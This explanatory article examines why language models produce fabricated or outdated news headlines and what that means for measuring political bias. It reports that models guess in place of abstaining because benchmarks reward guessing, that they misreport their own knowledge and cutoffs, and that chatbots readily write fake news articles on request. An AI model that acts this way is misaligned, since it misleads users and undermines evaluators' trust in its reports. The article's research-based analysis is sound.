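# Fabricated and Outdated News Claims in Language Model Output, and What They Do to Measurements of Political Bias

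## What is a fabricated or outdated news claim?

A fabricated news claim is a statement that a language model writes in the style of news about an event, quotation or figure that never existed. An outdated news claim was true at some earlier date, but the model presents it as current. Both appear when someone asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude for headlines or a short news item on a contested subject like immigration or the death penalty. The chatbot usually responds with a *news-style claim*, a short, confident statement about something that has supposedly just happened. Some of these events are recent, but others happened years ago or never happened.

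Such claims can mislead researchers as well as readers. Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models for headlines on political topics and scored each model's leaning from the text. They note that they did not consider the effect of *hallucination*, which they define as content that "deviates from factual accuracy". Researchers usually use the word for model output that is unsupported by the facts or by a supplied source.

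### From training text to headline

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer takes a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web, and adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To answer a request, the program calculates a probability for every possible next piece, picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training turns the program into an assistant that follows instructions, but it still writes one piece at a time.

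A language model does not look up events when it predicts the next word. After the words "Pope Francis calls on", it will give a high probability to "nations" or "world leaders" because journalists have written such sentences many times. The resulting sentence is often true, since much of what newspapers print is true, but the model can complete the pattern just as fluently when the event never happened.

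A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, warns in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may lack information about anything later. Every model is therefore already out of date when it is released. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model of that name was released on September 1, 2026, with a June cutoff, and will not be retired before September 2027. By then its training text will be at least fourteen months old.

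A single date describes a model's knowledge cutoff only roughly. Anthropic publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, that date is February 2025, although the training data run to July 2025. *Dated Data* (2024) compared the cutoffs that developers report with the *effective* cutoff, meaning the version of a resource such as Wikipedia that a model's knowledge matches. The two often differed drastically, partly because large web crawls contain material that does not match the date on the crawl.

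A model's own answer about its cutoff is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates cutoffs from outside, compares its estimates with the dates given by developers and by the models. For Claude 3 Opus, the developer gave August 2023, the model's answer was 2021, and the test found breaks in April and August 2023. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, a Chinese model, the model's answer was September 2023, ten months before the test's estimate.

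A language model has no clock, so it can learn the date only from the text it is given. According to a March 2026 version of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's chat apps include the current date in instructions that come before the user's first message. Those instructions do not apply to the API, the direct connection that programmers and researchers use, so a researcher who sends a request through it has to supply the date. Anthropic's older *Claude Opus 3 system prompt* (2024) told the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in August 2023" would when talking to someone from the present day.

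*Web search* is a tool that lets a model fetch current pages before it answers. The text of those pages is added to the request, and the model uses it when writing the answer. Search can supply information about events after the cutoff, along with dates and sources that a reader can open. The model still generates text in the same way, though, and it can fetch an old page or misread a new one. Users can switch search off in Claude's settings, and an administrator can disable it for a whole organization, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Two people who ask the same model the same question can therefore get answers based on information from months apart.

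In a *grounded task*, the model must use only a document that the user supplies, such as an article to summarize. Its output can be faithful to the document but wrong about the world. Suppose a user in 2026 supplies an article from February 2016, and the model writes that Pope Francis is calling for the abolition of the death penalty. The summary is faithful to the article but ten years out of date as news. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, lists fabricated facts, out-of-date statements and lack of fidelity to a cited source as separate faults. When a user asks for headlines without supplying a document, the headlines can only be checked against actual events.

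### Four states of a headline

A generated headline is in one of four states on the day someone reads it. The examples below come from the sample headlines on same-sex marriage that Bang and colleagues printed.

| State | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True and current | The event happened, recently enough to be news | "Taiwan Legalizes Same-Sex Marriage, Challenging Asian Norms", read in May 2019 |
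| Outdated | The event happened, but too long ago to be news | "President Obama Speaks Out in Support of Same Sex Marriage", read at any time since Obama left office in January 2017 |
| Fabricated | The event, quotation or figure never existed | "UAE legalizes same-sex marriage, becoming first Gulf state to do so", read in 2024, when the country had no such law |
| Uncheckable | The wording is too general to be true or false | "The Evolution of Same-Sex Marriage Laws", read at any time |

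The date of reading belongs in the table because a headline states that something happened and implies that it happened recently. Whether the implied claim is true depends on when someone reads the headline. "Taiwan Legalizes Same-Sex Marriage" was news in May 2019 but is outdated today, although the law still stands. How recent an event must be is partly a matter of choice, so a checker has to set a window, such as a week or a month, before calling a headline outdated.

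Some headlines imply a date without stating one. The model Solar generated the headline "Canada Celebrates 15 Years of Legalizing Same-Sex Marriage". Canada passed its law in July 2005, so the headline was current only in the summer of 2020. Solar also generated a claim that support for same-sex marriage had hit a record high in a US poll. That claim is true when a poll sets a record, but it is outdated once support falls in a later poll.

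Other headlines combine real elements into a false claim. Yi-chat, a Chinese model, wrote "California Supreme Court Rejects Proposition 8, Legalizing Same-Sex Marriage". The court legalized same-sex marriage in May 2008. Voters then passed Proposition 8 to end it, and the court upheld the proposition in 2009. The ruling in the headline is fabricated, but a checker who only confirms that the names are real will miss the error.

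### One headline, read on different days

Bang and colleagues quote this headline about the death penalty from Solar: "Pope Francis Calls on Nations to Abolish Death Penalty, Citing Inhumanity". To judge it, a checker first has to find the event it describes, but several events nearly fit.

The best candidate is Francis's *Angelus* (2016), a short address in St Peter's Square on February 21, 2016, in which he appealed "to the consciences of leaders" to reach an international consensus on abolition. The headline of Aleteia's report that day, *Pope Francis Calls World Leaders to Abolish the Death Penalty* (2016), is nearly the same as the model's. But Francis cited the commandment against killing and human dignity in that address, not inhumanity. He called the death penalty "an inhumane measure" in October 2017, in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the Meeting* (2017),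 but that speech was about Catholic doctrine and included no appeal to nations. Solar's headline combines the appeal from the 2016 address with the description of the death penalty from the 2017 speech.

Death Penalty Information Center's *Pope Francis, Responsible for Catholic Church's Anti-Death Penalty Teachings, Dies at 88* lists more candidates: an address to penal lawyers in 2014, a change to the Church's official teaching in 2018 and an encyclical (a formal letter on doctrine) in 2020. In December 2018, according to The Catholic Spirit's *Death penalty is fruit of laws lacking humanity, mercy, pope says*, Francis handed a delegation a text about laws "lacking in humanity and mercy", then set it aside and spoke off the cuff. Whether he "said" those words depends on whether handing over a written text counts as saying what is in it.

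So the checker needs to know which speech the headline refers to, when it was given, what Francis said, and how closely "citing inhumanity" has to match his words. On a strict reading, that phrase is a fabricated detail about a real event. A looser reading seems fairer, because human headline writers paraphrase this freely and "inhumanity" is a reasonable summary of an argument about dignity. Even on the looser reading, the version by another model, Mistral, in which Francis cites an "Infallible Moral Principle", would still contain a fabricated detail. Infallibility has a precise meaning in Catholic teaching, and Francis did not claim it in either the 2016 or the 2017 address.

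Pope Francis was alive and still speaking on the subject when Bang and colleagues published in 2024. The headline was true and current if he had repeated the appeal in the previous few weeks, and outdated if not. To call it outdated, a checker would have had to search everything he had recently said and find no such appeal.

On December 12, 2024, months after Solar produced its headline, the Vatican released a message in which Francis proposed "the elimination of the death penalty in all nations", as quoted in ANSA's *Pope calls for debt relief, abolition of death penalty* (2024). On its website, the US bishops' conference (USCCB) reported in the standfirst of *Pope calls for end to foreign debt, death penalty ahead of Jubilee* that Francis urged "nations to abolish the death penalty", which is nearly Solar's wording. Anyone who read Solar's headline that afternoon would have judged it true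 and current, although the model could not have drawn on the message. Independent Catholic News reported that Francis repeated the call to diplomats in January 2025.

The Vatican announced Francis's death on April 21, 2025. The headline became permanently outdated once his last appeal was no longer news, because he could not make another. It is still not fabricated, since the appeals were real. The headline also became easier to check, because there are no new speeches to search.

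The answer could change if the headline named Francis's successor, Leo XIV. He posted on October 10, 2026 that the death penalty is "inadmissible", according to Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo declares death penalty ‘inadmissible’ attack on dignity of human person* (2026). That week, "Pope Leo Calls on Nations to Abolish Death Penalty" would have had some basis in a recent event, though a checker would still have to decide whether restating a doctrine amounts to calling on nations to abolish the death penalty.

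### What the headline form leaves out

Headlines written by people have the same gaps. Euronews' *Pope Francis calls for death penalty to be scrapped worldwide* (2016) uses the present tense, as is conventional in English-language news, though the pope had already spoken. It gives no date or source and expresses no doubt. On a news site, the rest of the page makes up for this. Aleteia's report of the same appeal gives its date, credits Vatican Radio and quotes the pope at length. A model that writes a list of ten headlines leaves out the context readers need to interpret them, and readers will tend to fill in the missing date themselves, usually with today's.

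A ten-word headline also has no room for hedging. In an ordinary answer, a model can add that it is unsure or that its information may be old. The broadcasters' *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* calls for assistants to convey the level of certainty that a statement warrants. The better a model imitates headlines, the more confident and recent its claims will sound, regardless of what they are based on.

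### What "write 10 news headlines" asks for

The pope headline was a response to the prompt "Write 10 news headlines about the topic of 'Death Penalty'." The prompt can naturally be read as a request for real news, from someone who wants to catch up on the subject, or for sample headlines, from a teacher who needs material for a journalism class and would accept invented ones.

The wording suggests a request for sample headlines. "Write" means composing something, whereas "find" or "list" would point to existing headlines, and the request names no period or outlet. Bang and colleagues also used a version that asked for "Pro same-sex marriage news headlines", which sounds even more like a writing exercise. But most people do not use the word "news" for things that never happened. A model without web search cannot fully satisfy a request for real news anyway, though it can offer headlines from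 before its cutoff or decline.

Whether a fabricated headline is an *error* depends on how the request is read. If the user wanted news, the model has given false information. If the user wanted samples, the model did as asked, and any harm begins when somebody mistakes the samples for news. The four states describe how a headline compares with real events, so "UAE legalizes same-sex marriage" is fabricated under either reading.

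A model could ask whether the user wants real or invented headlines. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026), written for its chat apps, discourages opening with that question, since the model "tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification". It also instructs the model to avoid persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures, which comes close to ruling out an invented papal appeal. A simpler remedy is a line above the list saying that the headlines are made up. Users can also remove the ambiguity by requesting either fictional headlines or dated ones that real outlets published in the past month. Bang and colleagues' prompt did neither, so readers can't tell from the samples whether the headline about a law in the UAE was a factual error or intended as fiction.

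## Why does a model invent news instead of saying it does not know?

When a user wants real headlines and the model has none, it could decline or say that the information is missing, which researchers call *abstention*. Language models often make up a plausible headline instead. One cause is how they learn from text, and another is how developers grade them.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain both causes in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Kalai and Vempala made an early version of this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), extended it to models that respond to a prompt. The preprint includes a small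 demonstration that asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of them gave the right title or year.

### Why true training text still leads to false sentences

Errors in the training text can cause false output, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only on true sentences will still produce false ones.

A useful model has to write sentences it has never seen. It can do this safely where language follows a pattern. For example, after training on enough English text, it will spell new sentences correctly. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model trained on the birthdays of a million people has no basis for working out the next person's, although it can still write a normal sentence that gives a date.

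To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a sorting task. Take a large pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random, and label each one "valid" or "error". Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives every statement a probability: those above a certain cutoff count as valid and the rest as errors. A model that almost never writes false statements must give them very low probabilities, so it would sort the pile well. If the pile is hard to sort, the model will therefore write some false statements. The result is:

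error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile mislabelled) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible errors. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If δ is also small, a model that mislabels 10% of the pile will write false statements about 20% of the time or more.

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model is *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. Kalai and colleagues need only a weak version of this for language models, in which statements above the cutoff make up about the same share of the model's output as of real text. Training pushes δ towards zero, because a model for which these shares differ could predict text better just by scaling those statements' probabilities up or down.

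Calibration also explains why a model does not learn to write "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person. People who write a sentence about someone's birthday usually know the date, so they rarely write that they don't. A model that abstained for every unfamiliar person would do so far more often than the people who wrote its training text, and would predict that text less well. Even if the training text contained many abstentions, the model would also imitate the sentences that give a date.

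### Facts that appear only once

A model makes more errors on facts that appear rarely in its training data. In a simplified setting where each question has one arbitrary answer, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

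A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of training facts that appear only once to estimate how often a model will be asked about facts it has never seen. If a birdwatcher has 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that turned up only once, there are probably many more rare species around, and the chance that the next bird belongs to a new one is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of training facts appear once, about 20% of later questions will concern a fact that the model has never seen. A calibrated model will still answer these questions with a date, and 364 of every 365 such guesses will be wrong.

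Many of the details that make a headline specific are facts of this kind. Kalai and colleagues mention obituaries and town meeting notes as places where facts appear only once. Local newspapers add more every day, such as the tally of a council vote or the name of a person charged with a crime. The phrases around those details, like "council votes to" or "becoming first state to", appear thousands of times. A model therefore learns the form of a headline much better than the facts that belong in it. Solar's headline about the UAE legalizing same-sex marriage has an ordinary form but describes an event that did not happen.

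A model is less likely to invent details about big stories, because many outlets repeat the same names and dates. But a request for news pushes it towards recent events, and anything after its training cutoff is missing from its training text. A model should also invent more when it is asked for many headlines on a narrow topic. It can use a famous event if asked for one headline about the death penalty, but it will soon run out of real events if it has to write ten about last month's rulings in Ohio. Kalai and colleagues did not measure how many news facts appear only once, so their theory does not predict what share of headlines will be false.

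### Objections to the statistical argument

Kalai and Vempala's theory covers fabricated claims but not outdated ones. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same theory, notes that the original version has no separate notion of truth and counts any statement that the source documents could contain as a fact. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates only when it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, "Taiwan Legalizes Same-Sex Marriage" stays valid forever, because old newspapers contain it. The 2026 version divides statements into valid ones and errors, so validity can mean actual truth. But it still assumes that everything in the training text is valid, so it cannot explain a sentence that was true in 2019 and is misleading now.

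Chatbots also became notorious for inventing the titles of books and papers. A real title usually appears in many places, including library catalogues and other papers' reference lists, so few titles should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that chatbots instead invent titles because a neural network stores them less reliably than a database would.

They illustrate errors of this type with an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it cannot match "her mind" to the first and "his mind" to the second. It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. Solar's headline about Pope Francis looks more like this type of error than an error about a one-off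 fact. Several outlets had reported the 2016 appeal, but the model attached a description from another speech to it. This second cause makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, since the theory can now account for errors about common facts as well as rare ones.

The most important limitation is that the proof applies to calibrated models, and a finished chatbot may not be calibrated. Developers can train it to abstain more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues agree, and say that a model that never hallucinates *should* be poorly calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. So the statistical argument explains where invented facts come from, but not why they persist after later training meant to remove them.

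### How grading makes guessing pay

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers grade them in a way that favours guessing. Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so answering "I don't know" scores zero, the same as an error.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses *c* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than abstaining earns when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

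| Penalty for an error (*c*) | Guessing pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for a guess with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. But if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, a model with a 60% chance of being right should abstain.

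Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten widely used benchmarks, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses real conversations between users and chatbots, so its tasks are the closest of the ten to a request for headlines. Another language model grades each response out of 10. A response that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair one with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A model that declined to write ten headlines could therefore easily score lower than one that made them up.

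Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. Counting only correct answers puts o4-mini ahead. Subtracting a point for each error puts GPT-5-mini ahead, with about −5 points per 100 questions compared with about −56 for o4-mini.

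Another experiment tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but gave fewer correct answers. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, a method they call an *open rubric*. When errors carried no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. With these changes, all four models scored higher with the safeguard than without it at every penalty, including zero.

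These experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but they don't show that the scores caused today's models to guess. To establish that, someone would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose their data and methods with benchmark scores in mind, which is plausible but harder to measure. They also concede that real users rarely say how serious an error would be. A model that abstains sensibly when told the scoring rule may therefore still guess in an ordinary chat.

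### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a benchmark called AA-Omniscience to measure guessing. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models answer the benchmark's 3,000 questions without web search or other tools. The subjects include law, health, business and software. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the *hallucination rate* as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions. The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one.

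The rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The calculation leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. For three of the models, the published figures are enough to work out the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly. The firm's net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so it corresponds to *c* = 1.

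| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Net score (*c* = 1) | Score if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | about 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | 54 | about 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | 46 | about 42 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers of the three models and also the most wrong ones. It would rank first with no penalty for wrong answers, second with a penalty of 1, and last by a wide margin with a penalty of 3.

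The spread from 4% to 59% and the changes between one company's models suggest that developers have a lot of control over guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. The rate later rose again, to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some of the grading has changed too. In the latest version of its overall index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, answers a quarter wrongly and declines the rest, one more guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above about two-thirds. This penalizes guessing, but the two measures make up only 15% of the index.

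The AA-Omniscience figures do not show how often these models fabricate news. Each question in the test has a definite answer, and a model can abstain on one question and answer the next. A request for ten headlines has no single correct answer and is not divided into separate questions that the model can skip.

### The pull of the headline form

"I don't know" is a normal reply to someone who asks when a law passed, but it doesn't fit in a list of headlines. Newspapers don't print headlines saying they don't know whether anything happened, so a model that imitates headlines has almost no examples of abstention to follow. To abstain, it has to comment on the task instead of writing a headline.

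Asking for exactly ten headlines makes this harder. A model that can produce only four about real events must supply six more or fail to follow the instruction. Benchmarks may add to the pressure. IFEval, one of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, tests whether a model follows instructions about form, such as writing at least 300 words without commas. It has no specific option for abstaining.

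A model can fill the list without stating anything false by writing headlines that make no checkable claim, such as "The Evolution of Same-Sex Marriage Laws". This is the closest it can come to abstaining in this format. But these headlines are weak as news because they leave out who did what, and adding names or figures gives the model more chances to be wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The most relevant experiment used SimpleQA questions instead of headlines. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, its abstentions on the same questions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, so roughly nine out of ten of the additional answers were wrong.

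Instructions can also reduce guessing, but not enough. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always abstained more when the stated penalty for an error went up. Yet with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still guessed so often that they would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

The prompt "Write 10 news headlines" resembles the instruction to guess, because it requires an output and gives no reward for leaving one out. How much this matters for headlines is still unknown. Researchers could test this directly by giving models the same topics with two instructions, one asking for ten headlines and the other for *up to* ten about events the model is confident took place. They could then count the fabricated claims in each set.

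### Fiction on request

Chatbots also write false news because people ask them to. *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* (Sood, August 2026) reports on an investigation in which the biggest chatbots could still generate convincing fake articles, and ChatGPT was the easiest to manipulate.

A chatbot that writes a fake article on request is not necessarily mistaken about the facts. The user knows the story is false, and the model might have answered correctly if asked for the facts. In Kalai and colleagues' theory, whether a response is valid depends on the prompt, so a fake article can be a valid response to a request for one. The August finding measures how readily chatbots comply with such requests, so it is weak evidence of how often they invent events when a user wants real news.

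The two problems also need different remedies. Training a model to abstain whenever it is unsure may not stop it from writing a fake article on request, and a model could still invent a court ruling when a user asks about the news even if it refuses to write disinformation.

Bang and colleagues' ambiguous prompt lies between these cases. Researchers could test how the model interpreted it by changing one word to ask for "10 *real* news headlines". Any headlines the model still fabricated would clearly be errors. If most of the fabrications disappeared, the model had probably treated the original prompt as a writing exercise. The new prompt should still ask for ten headlines, because allowing fewer would also make it easier to abstain, and researchers could not tell which change had caused any drop in fabrication.

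## Why does a model present old news as current?

If a model's training text ends before April 2025, it contains no report of Pope Francis's death, so the model may well write a headline about his latest appeal. Models also give outdated answers about changes that happened long before their cutoff. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2, an older model from Meta, who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It named Thomas Tuchel, who left in December 2020. The model's training text runs to about September 2022, and by then the club had appointed two more coaches.

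### Why older facts outweigh newer ones

A model probably presents old news as current because its training data contains more text about older facts than about recent ones. Journalists report an event on the day, but people go on writing about it for years in histories, reference works, court papers and the background paragraphs of later articles. When a developer collects training text, an event from five years ago has therefore had more time to build up coverage than one from last month.

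The year mentioned most often in a model's training text can be more than a decade before the text ends. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on text that runs to 2023. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases such as "In 2015" in that text. The most common year was 2008 in the main collection and 2010 in a smaller, higher-quality set that the developers used afterwards.

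Suppose a state governor leaves after eight years and a successor takes over three months before a model's training cutoff. If 500 web pages a month name the current governor, the training text contains 48,000 pages naming the old governor and 1,500 naming the new one. A model that matched those proportions would name the old governor 97% of the time. The older pages also call the old governor "the governor", not "the former governor", because that was accurate at the time.

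A real model can do better than this, because some newer pages explain that the old governor has left, and the dates on a page can help the model match the right name to it. But the question "Who is the governor?" contains no date, and neither does a request for ten headlines.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested whether models that name a job's former holder have also learned the successor's name. From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they took 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 in jobs including head of government, chief executive and head coach. For each handover, they compared the probabilities that four small open models gave to the old and new names, both after a plain question and after one that began with "As of" and a date.

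For 4% to 10% of the handovers where a model could produce the new name when given a date, it preferred the old name when given no date. In the three larger models, this happened most often for handovers in 2020 and 2021. Llama 3.1, which has more recent training text than the others, also had a substantial rate for 2022 to 2024. This pattern fits the idea that training text covers recent changes too little, but Hossain and colleagues did not count how many documents named each person, and they offer exposure to older text only as a hypothesis.

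Current models can show the same problem on a much larger scale. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, mostly by merging them. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province various old addresses were in. At least 20 models had information about the reform, because they could usually give the new province when the question mentioned the change. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of addresses.

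A question that uses an old address may lead a model to answer with the old province, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about places by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then usually gave the new province first, which suggests that the wording of the question explains much of their behaviour. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. The rates are probably higher than in the study of office-holders partly because the reform was more recent than the handovers, some of which were more than a decade old.

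### Where a model's knowledge stops

A developer's stated cutoff does not show how well a model knows the months before it. *LLMLagBench* measures this with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, or about seven a week. Its researchers, at the University of Lodz in Poland, collected about 80,000 news items and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions. They kept only questions that nobody could have answered before the event, such as when the actor Adan Canto died, which excluded questions about fixed dates like Cinco de Mayo.

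Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matches the reference answer. An algorithm then sorts the scores by event date and looks for abrupt drops. Grok-4, for example, averages 1.67 for events until November 2024, which is also the cutoff its developer gives.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Drops in score | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
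| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has the largest gap in this table. Its average score falls from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before its stated cutoff. The prompt told every model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but GPT-OSS-120B still attempted about two-thirds of the questions after the drop.

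*LLMLagBench* suggests that a model with two drops may have gone through separate stages of training. That is doubtful for the twelve models whose first drop is in February 2023, because they come from nine companies, which are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training at the same time. The questions may get harder at that point, or the companies may have used much of the same web text. The last drop is therefore the better guide to where a model's knowledge ends.

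The point at which a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. Llama 3.3 70B answers *LLMLagBench*'s questions fairly well for news up to September 2023. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that its answers about US economic figures and share prices were no better than chance for dates after mid-2021.

How current a model's knowledge is also depends on the type of document it comes from. *Dated Data* found that several older models' knowledge of *New York Times* articles extended to their stated cutoff in early 2020. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied the same general method to Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B best matched the pages as they stood in May 2019, more than four years before its cutoff. Wikipedia pages, unlike printed newspaper articles, are revised while old copies remain online. A model may therefore have been trained on reports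 of a recent event and still give outdated jobs for the people involved.

### What year a model takes it to be

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured which year a model treats as the present in two ways. One method uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a likely next word should be "was", and after "In 2050 there", it should be "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present or future tense is more likely than the past. Across 13 *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, this year was on average within about ten months of the training cutoff.

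The other way was to get the model to state the year. Base versions of OLMo 2 gave years that averaged between 2011 and 2016, although their training text ran to 2023. After *fine-tuning*, or further training, on sample conversations, they consistently gave 2023. When the researchers shifted every year in those conversations by a fixed number, the stated year shifted by about the same amount. So a chatbot without a date in its prompt will tend to give the year it learned from its sample conversations, however long ago that was.

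The researchers also asked about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics and the most recently inaugurated US president. They worded each question three ways and tested two sizes of OLMo 2, which makes 108 prompts for the base models and 108 for the fine-tuned ones.

| Version | Current | Real but older | Fabricated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4% | 81% | 15% | 0% |
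| Fine-tuned | 25% | about 17% | 5% | 54% |

Just over half of the fine-tuned models' answers were current. The study's figure of 25% fits 27 of all 108 prompts, and 50 answers were left after the refusals. The study's wording could also mean 25% of the answers, but 25% of 50 is not a whole number.

The study also defines "current" loosely, as correct at some point in 2023. Naming Joe Biden as the most recently inaugurated president therefore counted as current, although the study appeared in 2026.

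The base models gave outdated answers more than five times as often as fabricated ones. Fine-tuning reduced both, mainly by teaching the models to decline to answer. A request for ten headlines makes declining harder, so it could bring back some of the outdated answers. These models were small, and the percentages may not apply to the large ones behind popular chatbots.

### Can a model tell what it knows?

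Users can avoid this problem by asking for just the events that the model labels as certain, but only if those labels are reliable. Qian and colleagues tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. In one test, a model had to pick the correct figure from a short list. In another, it also had to label its answer as known or a guess.

GPT-5 got 76% right on the 1,340 facts the researchers used to measure knowledge, which excluded figures a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. But GPT-5 reported knowing only 38% of the full set, and it got 61% of the facts it reported not knowing right. For example, it reported not knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct price of $55.51 as its guess.

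Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite error. It claimed to know figures dated up to early 2023, although its accuracy had already fallen to chance for figures from seven quarters earlier. Two small Qwen models from China claimed to know about 70% of the facts but answered only 36% to 37% correctly, and guessing would have gotten about 27% right.

Telling a model to include only events it is sure about could make GPT-5 leave out real events, while Llama 3.3 might still include false ones. Multiple-choice questions probably make GPT-5 look more knowledgeable than it would when writing headlines, since picking a share price from a list is easier than writing it from memory.

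Elbadry and colleagues found that a model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether a fact has changed since the model's cutoff. They paired each changed fact with an unchanged one and tested which of the two each detection method rated as more suspect. Methods based on confidence, consistency or apparent truthfulness picked the changed fact 49% to 56% of the time, about what chance would give. A simple classifier that used the model's internal calculations picked it 80% to 93% of the time.

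The models had not read about these changes, so the classifier probably detects facts that are *likely* to have changed. In a simulation where a fifth of the facts could be checked, it caught 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for a simpler method based on how often such facts change. The classifier needs access to a model's internal calculations, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

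### Denying events that did happen

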